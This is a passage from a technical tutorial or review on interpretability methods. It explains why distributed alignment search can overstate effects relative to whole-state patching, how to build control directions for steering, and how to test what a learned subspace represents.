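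Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels "illusory" and "genuine" are partly arbitrary in the toy network, since rotating its hidden layer makes the illusory direction take the place of the genuine one. They also consider whether the MLP contains two meaningful signals that cancel. They think this unlikely, mainly because their argument predicts a seemingly causal direction in almost every MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs contributed to the task. That judgement seems right for the MLP, but it leaves open how to interpret a residual-stream direction that has a larger effect than patching the whole state.

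### Why a part can exceed the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, a recent preprint, answer this with a simple decomposition. Let $\Delta = h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}$ be the change in the state between the two runs, and let $w$ be the gradient of the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer, taken halfway between the two states. Patching along a unit direction $d$ moves the state by $(d^\top\Delta)\,d$, so to first order its effect is

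$$e(d) \approx (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta).$$

If $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are perpendicular unit vectors that together span the whole space, their effects add up to

$$\sum_j (w^\top d_j)(d_j^\top\Delta) = w^\top\Delta,$$

which is the first-order effect of patching the whole state. A single direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining directions have a negative total, that is, if patching the rest of the state would move the output back.

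In their two-dimensional example, $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1.

| Direction patched | Unit vector | Movement of the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the state | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Gradient | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Halfway between them | (0.92, 0.38) | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.207 |
| Perpendicular to the halfway direction | (−0.38, 0.92) | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.207 |

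The halfway direction has the largest effect. Patching it moves the state by only 0.85 along the first coordinate, but also by 0.35 along the second, to which the output is equally sensitive. The inputs don't differ in the second coordinate, so switching them never produces that second movement. Patching the perpendicular direction would undo the movement along the second coordinate, and the two effects add up to 1. The excess of 0.207 therefore comes from that movement and doesn't measure how well the direction isolates the variable.

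If the gradient is $(0, 1)$ instead, the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant. Patching the whole state then has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction, $(0.71, 0.71)$, has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues describe this case, so the same geometry can produce both their dormant pathway and an ordinary excess, at different angles.

For many pairs of inputs, the average effect is $d^\top M d$, where

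$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[w\Delta^\top + \Delta w^\top\big].$$

The sum of the eigenvalues of $M$ is the average effect of whole-state patching, and the largest eigenvalue is the largest average effect of patching any single direction. If an objective always rewards a larger effect, training moves the direction towards the top eigenvector. Cross-entropy, the usual DAS loss, is close to such an objective because it keeps falling until the patched model gives the source's answer a probability of 1, and whole-state patching usually leaves that probability well below 1. A loss with a fixed target stops rewarding a larger effect once the effect reaches the target.

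If the pairs share one gradient direction, or their states all change along one line, the largest possible effect depends on a single angle $\theta$ between the average change in the state and the gradient:

$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole state}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

This gives a ratio of 1.207 at the example's 45 degrees, 1.5 at 60 degrees, 3.4 at 80 degrees and 6.2 at 85 degrees. Under the same condition, the average change and the gradient direction each give exactly the effect of the whole state, as in the table, and only directions between them give more. So when the inputs differ along one line, a mean difference shouldn't produce an excess, but DAS with cross-entropy should.

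The formula also shows that the puzzle doesn't require a strictly dormant direction. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the angle is about 72 degrees, and patching the best direction would have 2.1 times the effect of patching the whole state. The illusory direction in their example has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so the size of its effect would not reveal that it is illusory.

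### Changing only the loss

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the account in 14 base models from six families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The 90 tasks covered grammar, sentiment, factual recall and indirect object identification. They excluded combinations of model and task with too few test pairs or no reliable effect of the input, which left 1,168.

The comparison began at the readout, the output of the last block at the last token. Everything that affects the next-token prediction passes through the readout, so patching all of it has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. The reference value at this site is therefore the total effect $T$.

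For tasks with two fixed answers, the gradients of all pairs point in almost the same direction there. The median angle between this gradient direction and the average change in the state was 79.7 degrees, so the best single direction should have about 3.3 times the total effect. The middle half of the angles ranged from 73.1 to 83.2 degrees, which corresponds to ratios of 2.2 to 4.7. The angle, computed from the training pairs before any direction was trained, predicted the largest effect on the test pairs with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. These figures exclude Gemma-2-9B, which caps its logits and fits the linear approximation less well.

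They then trained rank-one DAS with different losses from the same random starts:

| Loss | Result at the readout |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the source's answer | Median effect of 1.64 to 3.00 times $T$, depending on the model |
| Divergence from the source run's next-token probabilities | Median effect of 0.91 to 1.06 times $T$, depending on the model |
| Squared error from each pair's total effect | Median distance of 3.0% from $T$ |

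In 1,124 of the 1,168 cases, some direction had an effect reliably above $T$, and minimising cross-entropy found one above $T$ in 1,096 of them. Nearly all of the other 28 came from grammar tasks where the base answer was "ever", which the models gave a probability of less than 1%. Making such an unlikely answer even less likely barely reduces cross-entropy, but it can change the log odds a great deal.

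The model, data, site and starting directions stayed the same, so the loss must have caused the difference. This is strong evidence about the source of the excess, but weaker evidence about which direction is correct. Training with a squared error aimed at $T$ is bound to produce an effect near $T$ if a direction with that effect exists, and many directions can have the same effect. Switching to that loss therefore gives a more realistic number without showing whether the direction represents the intended variable.

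One alternative explanation is that whole-state patching also transfers a second feature that works against the target, which would make the reference too low. Six of the grammar tasks changed the subject noun as well as its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt these tasks so that only the number changed, and cross-entropy still exceeded $T$ in all 84 combinations of model and task.

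Testing on new inputs doesn't remove the excess either. With new templates for the two-name task, DAS exceeded $T$ in all 13 models that had usable data. Testing on held-out inputs catches a direction that has memorised particular names or facts, but not a sideways push that works on every input. The excess often disappeared when the test used a different grammatical construction or a different kind of sentiment prompt. The median DAS effects were then 0.45 and 0.83 times $T$ respectively, and in many of these cases no single direction could exceed $T$.

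A higher rank can also change the comparison, so a rank-one score below the whole-state effect $T$ does not guarantee that a larger subspace trained the same way would stay below it. When the two-name task drew on twenty different names, no single direction could match $T$ in any model, because the pairs contrasted too many different answers. From rank 16 upwards, DAS exceeded $T$ in every case.

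The excess grows with model size. From the smallest to the largest of three sizes in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama, the largest effect available to a single direction rose by a median of 24% to 41% per task, and the effect of cross-entropy DAS rose by 16% to 29%. From Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-32B, they rose by a further 18% and 9% respectively. These effects are already measured in multiples of $T$, so dividing by $T$ doesn't remove the growth. Someone comparing only DAS scores could therefore conclude that larger models represent a concept more strongly along one direction, when part of the increase arises because training can push the effect further in larger models.

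### Effects at sites the network hardly uses

Before the readout, patching one position does not replace everything that affects the output, because later layers still use information from the other positions. The reference effect of patching the whole state must therefore be measured at each site, and it can exceed the total effect $T$. In Pythia-410M, whole-state patching at the adjective and verb of a movie review produced about 120% of $T$ at two layers, since a run that mixes two inputs can give a more extreme output than either input alone.

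Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped 78 tasks in six models of up to one billion parameters. They divided each sentence into regions, such as the subject or the verb, and trained a DAS direction at the last token of every region in every second layer. Among the 18,221 sites that the change in the input reaches, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489, or about 90%. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 times $T$. The excess occurred at 94% to 97% of sites in the grammar tasks and at 53% to 81% in the others. Maps of four larger models on three grammar tasks looked similar, but three tasks are too few for a test.

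Patching a site alone may have little effect because a second region has to change with it. To allow for this, they also measured how much effect each site added when they patched it together with one other region of the same layer, and took the larger of the two values as the site's effect "in its best context". The DAS effect still exceeded this higher value at 15,998 sites.

At 4,300 sites, nearly a quarter of the total, patching the whole state had no significant positive effect even in its best context, but patching along the DAS direction changed the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz call these effects off-route, because the network doesn't measurably carry the information through those sites on these inputs. Most of the effects were small, with a median of $0.04T$, but one in ten was above $0.43T$. If we looked only at DAS scores, we could mistake these sites for part of the mechanism.

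Much of the excess came from changes in attention. An attention head gives each position a score, and the softmax turns the scores into weights. If a position has a weight of 1%, its score must rise by about 4.6 before the weight reaches a half. Let $a$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the state at the site. Whole-state patching changes the score by about $a^\top\Delta$, while the best single direction can change it by

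$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(a^\top\Delta + \|a\|\,\|\Delta\|\big).$$

If the two vectors are perpendicular, patching the whole state does not change the head's attention, but a trained direction can still raise the score enough for the head to attend to the site.

One experiment measured how much of an effect depends on attention by freezing every later attention pattern at its value from the base run. This removed 58% of the summed excess of DAS's effects over those of whole-state patching, and 75% of the summed off-route effects. Whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect, so freezing attention doesn't simply weaken every intervention. The formula explains how a trained direction can redirect attention, but it predicted where this would happen no better than simpler measures.

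The target of the loss also mattered at these sites. When directions were trained with a squared error toward the total effect $T$, their effects still exceeded the site's whole-state effect, by a median of 0.09 times $T$, because most sites produce only a fraction of $T$ on their own. When the target was the site's own whole-state effect, the trained effects stayed close to it. Untrained directions can also exceed the whole-state effect. Outside the indirect-object tasks, the summed effects of the mean difference and the mean gradient were 0.88 and 0.93 times that of whole-state patching, but the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the whole-state effect.

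### States that no input produces

Patching part of a state can create a combination of values that never occurs when the model processes text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Grant and colleagues, divides these divergences into two kinds. Some are harmless because they lie in directions that don't affect behaviour. Others, which the paper calls pernicious, activate hidden pathways and change what the model does.

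All natural states of the toy network have the form $(x, 0, x)$. Patching the third entry gives $(1, 0, 5)$, which no input produces, but it differs from the natural state $(5, 0, 5)$ only in the first entry, which doesn't affect the output. Patching the combined direction gives $(3, 2, 1)$, where the second entry is nonzero and does affect the output. So an intervention that produces an unnatural state isn't necessarily misleading, but an experimenter has to find out whether the unnatural part causes the effect.

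Checking the size of the intervention won't reveal this, because patching along one direction never moves the state further than patching the whole state does. In the toy network, the illusory patch moves the state by $(2, 2, 0)$, half as far as the natural change of $(4, 0, 4)$. Off-route effects look like pernicious divergences from the outside, as Tanyel and Ayvaz note, and they arise in unmodified models on ordinary tasks. It is not known whether some other input could activate the same pathways. If one could, Wu and colleagues' view that such effects are evidence of hidden structure would have more support.

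### What happens to published rankings

CausalGym, a benchmark by Arora and colleagues, compares seven ways of finding a direction on 29 grammar tasks. It scores each method by how far patching moves the log odds, taking the best region at every layer and averaging over layers. DAS scores highest, and its published score is higher than that of whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size. Four of the other methods score higher than whole-state patching in only 92 of their 1,044 combined comparisons.

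Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swapped the token positions of the base and source inputs, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this, the mean difference and the probes scored nearly as high as whole-state patching on those tasks. DAS still scored highest on all 19 at each of the five model sizes they retested. But when they rebuilt the maps in six models, DAS's lead over whole-state patching was almost exactly the amount by which its effect exceeded what the same sites produce in their best context. The ranking therefore identifies the method that changes the output most, and DAS's lead is not evidence that it found better sites or cleaner directions.

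CausalGym's account of where the information travels was better supported. In Pythia-1B, the path it inferred for words such as "any", which need a word like "no" earlier in the sentence, matched the sites where whole-state patching had its largest effects. DAS also showed effects at the earlier word in layers where the network no longer seemed to use it.

A second published result shows why intervals matter here. Tigges and colleagues reported that patching a single sentiment direction at every position of a layer in Pythia-1.4B achieved 109.8% of the total effect, where patching the whole state gives exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code and got 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. The interval included 100% in six of seven models and lay below it in the other, so these scores are not reliable evidence that patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole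 state.

Benchmarks that count correct answers can miss cases where DAS has a larger effect than patching the whole state. DAS moved the log odds further than whole-state patching did at 16,489 sites. At 322 of them, both methods got every test pair right. At 8,800, DAS changed significantly more answers than whole-state patching did.

### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect in this way:

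1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site in its best context, with a confidence interval. At the readout this is the total effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the interval for the ratio lies above one, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If whole-state patching has no reliable positive effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

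In every case, the learned patch is also repeated with attention frozen. The comparison needs at most five patched forward passes per test pair and no gradients.

The worked example uses Qwen2.5-0.5B and the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". The source input replaces the positive adjective and verb with negative ones, and the output measure is the log odds of "terrible" over "great". All effects in the table are multiples of $T$.

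| Site | Learned effect | Whole state, best context | Ratio | Learned effect, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.102 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | | 0.006 |

Patching the whole state at "cherished" accounts for about 10% of the sentiment's influence on the answer (interval 9.3% to 11.0%), while patching only the learned direction there gives an effect of 86%. The learned effect is 8.5 times as large (interval 7.8 to 9.3), and freezing attention removes 89% of it. So the word contributes a little at that layer, but nearly all of the learned effect comes from making later heads attend to it more than they normally would. At the readout, the learned effect also greatly exceeds the whole-state effect,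 but the excess doesn't depend on attention.

The reference covers only the last token of each region and at most one other region, so it can miss an effect spread over several words. A site may also have a larger effect in combination with other sites than a single-site patch can show, so a ratio below one, as at "sweet" in layer 2, isn't evidence against a direction. The experiments used patching in base models, and it is unknown how far the numbers apply to steering or to chat models.

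The comparison also makes sense only when the hypothesis predicts that the patched run will give the source's own answer. In the price-range pair used to illustrate DAS, patching the lower-bound variable should change the answer from No to Yes, while patching the whole state leaves it at No. A correct subspace should therefore have a larger effect than the whole state, so the experimenter needs a different reference for such tasks.

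A direction can have a ratio of exactly one without representing the intended variable. The illusory direction in the toy network does, because it reproduces the full effect of the source input through an entry that the network never uses.

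## Testing specificity and what the subspace represents

Even if a "truth" direction reliably makes a model answer more questions correctly, many other directions might do the same, in which case the effect isn't specific to this one. Researchers can test for this by comparing it with control directions. A direction that passes this test might still represent the model's inclination to say Yes rather than the truth. To distinguish the two, researchers need to include questions whose correct answer is No.

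### Control directions, from weak to strong

The simplest control is a random direction of equal norm. The experimenter draws each entry from a normal distribution, scales the vector to the length of the learned one and steers with the same strength. If the learned direction has a larger effect, vector length alone can't explain the difference. This is a weak test because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, and many random directions hardly change the output.

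A stricter control uses shuffled labels. The experimenter swaps the two labels in each matched pair with probability one half, then computes the mean difference as before. The texts, the site and the method stay the same, but the labels are now unrelated to the concept. This catches effects that come from the texts or the method.

The remaining control matches the side effect. The experimenter scales a random direction until it changes the model's predictions on unrelated text as much as the learned direction does. For small steps and a KL budget of $\kappa_0$, steering along $v$ changes the output measure by about

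$$\Delta \approx \sqrt{2\kappa_0}\;\frac{v^\top g}{\sqrt{v^\top F v}},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the measure and $F$ is the Fisher matrix. All directions then disturb the model equally, so they differ only in how much of the disturbance reaches the measure.

Raj ran all three controls on the 109 frozen combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength, with 20 control directions of each kind per combination. To match side effects, Raj used 48 prompts about the six other behaviours and accepted a random direction if its KL divergence was within 10% of the learned direction's. The learned directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144).

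| Control | Mean gain of the control | Combinations where the learned gain exceeds the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal norm | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random, equal side effect | 0.003 | 84% |

The near-zero means are weak evidence that the controls have little effect. A random direction is as likely to be $r$ as $-r$, and small pushes along these have opposite effects, so the mean gain would be close to zero even if every random direction changed the model a lot. The same symmetry applies to shuffled labels. The spread of the control effects is more informative, and the last column accounts for it.

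With only 20 directions, however, the 97.5th percentile lies between the two largest values, so a random direction would exceed it 5% to 10% of the time rather than 2.5%. Raj therefore treats the percentages as descriptive evidence, not as significance tests. This caution matters most for individual combinations. Across all 109, chance would produce at most about 10% in the last column, so the learned directions as a group clearly have an effect that the controls don't.

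### Why shuffled labels are hard to beat

Shuffled labels were the hardest control to beat in Raj's study, even though they don't match the side effect. In Llama 3.1, the learned direction exceeded the shuffled-label controls' 97.5th percentile in only 53% of combinations. *SteerCheck* offers a likely reason, based on 960 control directions in Qwen3-14B, all with the same side effect. The learned direction, meant to reduce sycophancy, moved the log odds by 4.23.

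| Control, all with equal side effect | 95th percentile of the effect | Directions above 4.23 | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the learned direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random within the top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25% |

A quarter of the shuffled directions pointed largely the same way as the learned one. The four shuffled directions that outperformed it all had cosine similarities between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they were close to being copies.

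To see how this happens, imagine that the two states in every pair differ by exactly the same vector. Flipping some of the pairs shortens the average difference but leaves it on the same line, and rescaling then restores its full length. The "control" is always the learned direction or its negative. More generally, if $d_i$ is the difference within pair $i$ and $u$ is the learned direction, the cosines between the shuffled directions and $u$ have a standard deviation of about

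$$A = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(d_i^\top u)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\,\|d_i\|^2}}.$$

For the sycophancy direction, $A$ was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. The formula doesn't depend on the number of pairs, so collecting more pairs doesn't solve the problem. This control can distinguish less as the differences become more consistent.

The learned direction failed against shuffled labels by the criterion *SteerCheck* had fixed in advance. The cosines don't overturn that result, but they make it weak evidence that the direction is unspecific. Researchers should report the cosines alongside the comparison, since doing so takes no extra runs of the model. They can also flip exactly half of the pairs, which cancels whatever all the differences share. In a later experiment, *SteerCheck* flipped eight of every 16 pairs. A direction for continuing English text in French then beat every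 control in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so a direction can pass this kind of test. A direction for reducing toxicity passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

### How many random directions a tail needs

If $B$ random directions produce $b$ effects at least as large as the learned one, the usual estimate of the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

With $B$ control directions, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. Twenty directions can't give a p-value below about 0.048, and reaching 0.025 takes at least 39. Reaching 0.01 takes 99, or 299 per control if the experimenter corrects for comparisons with three kinds of control. *SteerCheck* first used 100 directions per control, but the corrected p-value could not fall below about 0.03, so it increased the number to 320.

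Those are the minimum numbers of random directions needed to pass a test when none of them does better, and estimating the tail takes more. The standard error of an estimated tail share $q$ is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/B}$. For a tail of 2.5%, it is 1.6 percentage points with 100 directions and 0.5 with 1,000. A few hundred directions are enough to test one finding, and about 1,000 give a usable estimate of the 97.5th percentile. Each direction needs its own run over the test inputs, so it makes sense to fix the layer and strength first and run the full set of controls only at those settings.

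### A random direction that changed the stories

Testing only one or two random directions can mislead, because random directions can have effects of their own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would be social, meaning that it changes the relations between characters. They then steered OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, along the probe's direction while it wrote 100 stories per condition. Without steering, another language model labelled about 40% of the events as social.

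| Direction added | Change in social events, strength 16 | Change in social events, strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe direction | +17.1 points | +26.1 points |
| Its negative | −24.4 points | −32.7 points |
| One random direction | −6.6 points (−11.2 to −1.9) | −7.8 points (−12.9 to −2.7) |

The unit of strength is the standard deviation of the states' coordinates along the probe's direction. Both intervals for the random direction exclude zero.

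The probe's direction still had a larger effect than the random one, with both signs. At strength 16, the changes relative to the random direction were +23.7 and −17.8 points. But Jung and colleagues used a single random direction, which they acknowledge is a limited control, and only one sign of it. The drop of about seven points in the share of social events under that direction could be peculiar to it, or a general result of disturbing the model this much. If it is general, comparisons with unsteered stories understate the positive effect and overstate the negative one. The p-values against the random direction are below 0.001, but they cover only variation between stories, not between random directions.

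Reversing the sign of the push is a simple extra check. In Gemma-4-31B, a similar probe predicted social events about equally well. But in a pilot with 30 stories per condition, pushing in either direction at strength 8 lowered the share of social events, by 11.7 and 13.9 points. Most of those stories had become incoherent, so the change came from damage to the text. Even in OLMo, the effect wasn't confined to social events. Pushing towards them at strength 16 also lowered the share of events inside a character's mind by 7 points and of changes to the story's physical world by 10 points.

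### An "arithmetic truth" subspace that carried the answer

A subspace can pass all of these controls and still be mislabelled. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (ICML 2026) used DAS to look for a truth subspace in three instruction-tuned models performing arithmetic verification. The subspace it found could steer wrong answers towards the correct ones, which is the usual standard of success. On held-out samples, however, a probe for the truth performed at chance, while a probe for the model's own answer was perfect. The study concludes that the subspace encodes a bias in the model's predictions.

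The steering result and the probe results are compatible because the opposite of a wrong yes/no answer is always right. A subspace that controls only whether the model says Yes or No can correct every mistake, as long as the experimenter knows the correct answer and steers towards it. Steering towards correct answers therefore can't show that the subspace represents the truth.

The choice of test samples matters just as much. If a model answers 90% of the questions correctly, a subspace that encodes only its answers will predict the truth 90% of the time. A truth probe can be at chance while an answer probe is perfect only if the answers and the truth are unrelated in the test set. When this happens, the model may represent the truth somewhere else, or it may not have computed it at all on those samples. Prompting the models to reason step by step corrected their answers by a route that bypassed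 the subspace. This shows that they could do the arithmetic, but not that they had done it when they answered directly.

### Building the test for another concept

The test needs to compare the concept with another variable that usually accompanies it and could explain the same results. For truth, that variable is the model's answer.

1. Run the model on many questions and sort them into four groups by the true answer and the model's answer.
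2. Take equal numbers from each group. Knowing the model's answer now gives no information about the truth.
3. Fit two probes to the coordinates within the subspace, one for the truth and one for the model's answer, and score them on new templates. A subspace that carries only the answer gives about 50% for the truth.
4. Fit a truth probe to the whole state at the same site. If it also fails, the model may not represent the truth there, and the failure in step 3 doesn't count against the subspace in particular.
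5. Patch from sources on which the truth and the model's answer disagree.

Step 5 patches the subspace from a source question whose true answer is Yes, but which the model answers No, into two base questions, one that the model answers Yes and one that it answers No. If the subspace carries the model's answer, only the Yes answer changes, and if it carries the truth, only the No answer changes. Using both base questions matters because a single unchanged answer could also mean that the patch did nothing.

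The same design can be used for other concepts. For a "harmful request" direction, an obvious alternative is that it represents refusal. To distinguish the two, the experimenter needs harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful ones that it answers. These may be rare, so the experimenter often has to write inputs to produce them.

The same question arises when a model judges whether programs are correct. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) learns one DAS subspace per layer and probes each for two targets, whether the program is correct and whether the model's verdict on it is correct. It trains DAS only on programs that the model judges correctly. Because the verdict and the truth always agree on these programs, a subspace that carries either one would satisfy the training objective. Determining which one it carries requires testing it on programs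 that the model misjudges.

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes a probe that passed a specificity test. The probe was built to detect whether a model doing long multiplication follows the partial products in its written reasoning or recalls the answer. The labels came from replacing a partial product with a wrong value and checking whether the final answer changed. The probe could instead have been detecting whether the answer was correct. The two explanations predict different scores on samples where the model followed its partial products but had computed them wrongly, and so reached a wrong answer. A correctness detector would score these samples low, but the probe still classified them as following, so correctness doesn't explain its results.

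### Confounds in a cross-family audit

Apparent findings can also come from the way researchers measure. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, checked four claims about concepts and neurons in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The audit followed four rules:

- Select neurons, directions, layers and strengths on one part of the data and score them on another.
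- Scale every steering vector to a stated fraction of the residual norm.
- Compare each concept with a matched one. A "Paris" direction must raise the probability of Paris words relative to Tokyo words, a "Tokyo" direction must do the reverse, and random directions must do neither.
- Compare scores with those from shuffled labels or made-up concepts, and report intervals.

The matched concept is a stricter control than a random direction, because a "Tokyo" direction should also make a model talk about cities. Testing on separate data matters too, because in one model the selectivity $d'$ of the best single neurons fell from about 6 on the data used to choose them to about 2 on new data.

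| Apparent finding | Choice that affected it | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models are easier to steer | Raw units, probability of the first token only, fixed layer and strength | A positive effect at every size, with no clear trend |
| Number neurons only rise or fall steadily with the number | Ranking neurons by linear correlation | Neurons that peak at a middle value exist too |
| Chinese and English depend on separate neurons | How to measure a neuron's importance | Some language-specific structure, but not a reliable split |
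| A linear map of the world's cities | None | Readable in all 17 models |

With a raw coefficient, concepts seemed to become steadily easier to steer from the 0.6- to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. But the length of the raw vector ranged from 12% to 27% of the residual norm, with no consistent relation to model size, so the relative strength of the steering differed between models. With a fixed layer and strength, the share of concepts that passed the controls jumped between 25% and 88% from one size to the next. When the audit chose the layer and strength on other concepts, the share was 71% in the smallest model and 75% to 100% in the others.

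The audit shows convincingly that the original measurements couldn't support a trend, but its evidence that the corrections removed one is weaker. After all the corrections, the effect still grew by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.73. When the audit changed only the output measure and kept the raw units and the fixed setting, the slope was 0.22, so the remaining corrections didn't make it smaller. Wu and colleagues say that they found no detectable trend, not that there is none. Their intervals cover variation between concepts but not between models, even though the effect went from 9.4 to 17.2 to 6.9 across the three smallest models.

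The audit used only five random directions as controls, which can't give a p-value below 1/6. Some of the sentences used to build the "Paris" direction also contained the word Paris, which was one of the words in the output measure, so a direction that merely makes that word more likely could pass the test. Building the direction only from descriptions that leave out the name would check for this. The world map, the one finding that needed no correction, comes from probes alone, so it doesn't show that any model uses the map.

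### A label that describes only part of the effect

Researchers usually label a sparse autoencoder's feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, then check the label by steering at one typical strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) varied the strength instead. In Gemma-2-2B, one feature's top texts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", for statements such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". Steering against this feature with a strength of 200, about a quarter of the residual norm, reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61%. The share written as "we", as if the model were one of a group, rose from 6% to 100%. The answers remained fluent, with 98% of their normal lexical diversity.

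The label predicts the fall in disclaimers but not the new voice, so it is more incomplete than wrong. A "disclaimer" score alone would have missed the new voice, which was the larger change.

In Qwen3-1.7B, the label is more directly wrong. Adding a disclaimer feature should produce more disclaimers, but at a strength of 500 their share fell from 88% to 34%, and the model started writing about contemplation. This evidence is also weaker, because only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, though the standard check for broken text flagged none of the 96. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen and found no other coherent switch of this kind. The clean example therefore comes from one feature in one small model, tested on 36 answers to three prompts. It shows that a label can leave out a major effect, but not how often this happens.

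Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's other experiment shows how to test specificity when the controls also damage the text. When they steered against three Qwen features at once, 7 of 72 answers kept the format of a recipe or set of instructions but filled it with meaningless codes. Steering along fifty random directions, at a strength that distorted the state by about the same amount, produced this failure in 6 of 2,400 answers, although it also cut lexical diversity by a third. They then tried five other sets of three features that were active on the same kinds of prompt and had the same combined length. These sets often damaged the text more, but none of the 360 answers contained the codes. The type of damage therefore distinguished the original three features from the controls, which a count of damaged answers would not have done.

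## Designing a replication across models

Random directions, shuffled labels and whole-state patching can show that a direction has a specific effect, but only in the model tested. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that analysis of the components behind a behaviour usually covers one model, often at one checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved at some point in training). Researchers who find a mechanism in GPT-2 Small typically don't know whether GPT-2 Medium has it, or whether it would form again if GPT-2 Small were retrained from a different random seed.

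### What a result in one model supports

A successful intervention supports a claim about its average effect on a particular output, for one set of weights, at one site, and on inputs like those tested. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* uses refusal as an example. If replacing the state at a layer changes how often a model refuses, a researcher can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. The result doesn't show that this layer is *the* refusal mechanism, because other pathways might have the same effect. It also doesn't show that the effect extends to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a refusal).

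Papers often word their findings more strongly than this. A pilot audit in the same work covered 186 claims from 50 papers, and about half could be read as claiming more than the method had established. The audit was based on the verbs in each claim, such as "encodes" or "mediates", so it measured how loosely the claims were worded and not whether the findings were false.

A result from one model leaves at least five factors untested. The last factor in the table is post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a chat model.

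| Factor | Comparison that tests it | What usually changes along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Several runs of one design on the same data | Initial weights and the order of the data change together |
| Training data | One design trained on different data | Few such models exist, and other developers' models differ in much else |
| Size | Several sizes from one suite with the same data | Width, depth and number of attention heads |
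| Architecture | Models with different attention designs | Developer, data and post-training |
| Post-training | A base model and its chat version | Several stages of post-training |

Even the random seed used in training can affect a model's behaviour. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs of Pythia, a suite of open research models, at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The runs used different seeds but the same design and collection of text. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between runs settled at a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with sudden jumps in the training loss, so a researcher with a single model of that size would have had a one-in-five chance of studying an unusual one. The disagreement is a good reason not to assume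 that the runs use the same subspaces, though it doesn't show that they use different ones, since a small difference between runs can change the answer when two options score closely.

### Why vectors don't match entry by entry

Two models often have residual streams of different widths, so the dot product between their directions is undefined. Even when the widths match, the directions can't be compared directly because each model has its own basis. Applying one rotation throughout a transformer leaves its behaviour unchanged, as *ARO* (2026) also notes.

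This works exactly with RMSNorm, a common normalisation, because it divides the state by the root mean square of its entries, which a rotation leaves unchanged because it preserves length. LayerNorm, an older normalisation, also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices converts a LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm model.

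The toy model from the steering example shows what this means for a direction. Its log odds equal the second entry of the state. Suppose a second model is the same network with its residual stream rotated by 53 degrees, using the matrix

$$R = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & -0.8\\ 0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its log odds are then −0.8 times the first entry plus 0.6 times the second. The two models give identical outputs on every input, but the same vector has different effects in them:

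| Model | State before steering | Direction, with a = 3 | Log odds before | Log odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, −1) | (0.6, 0.8) | −1 | 1.4 |
| Rotated | (2.6, 1.8) | (−0.28, 0.96), the rotated direction | −1 | 1.4 |
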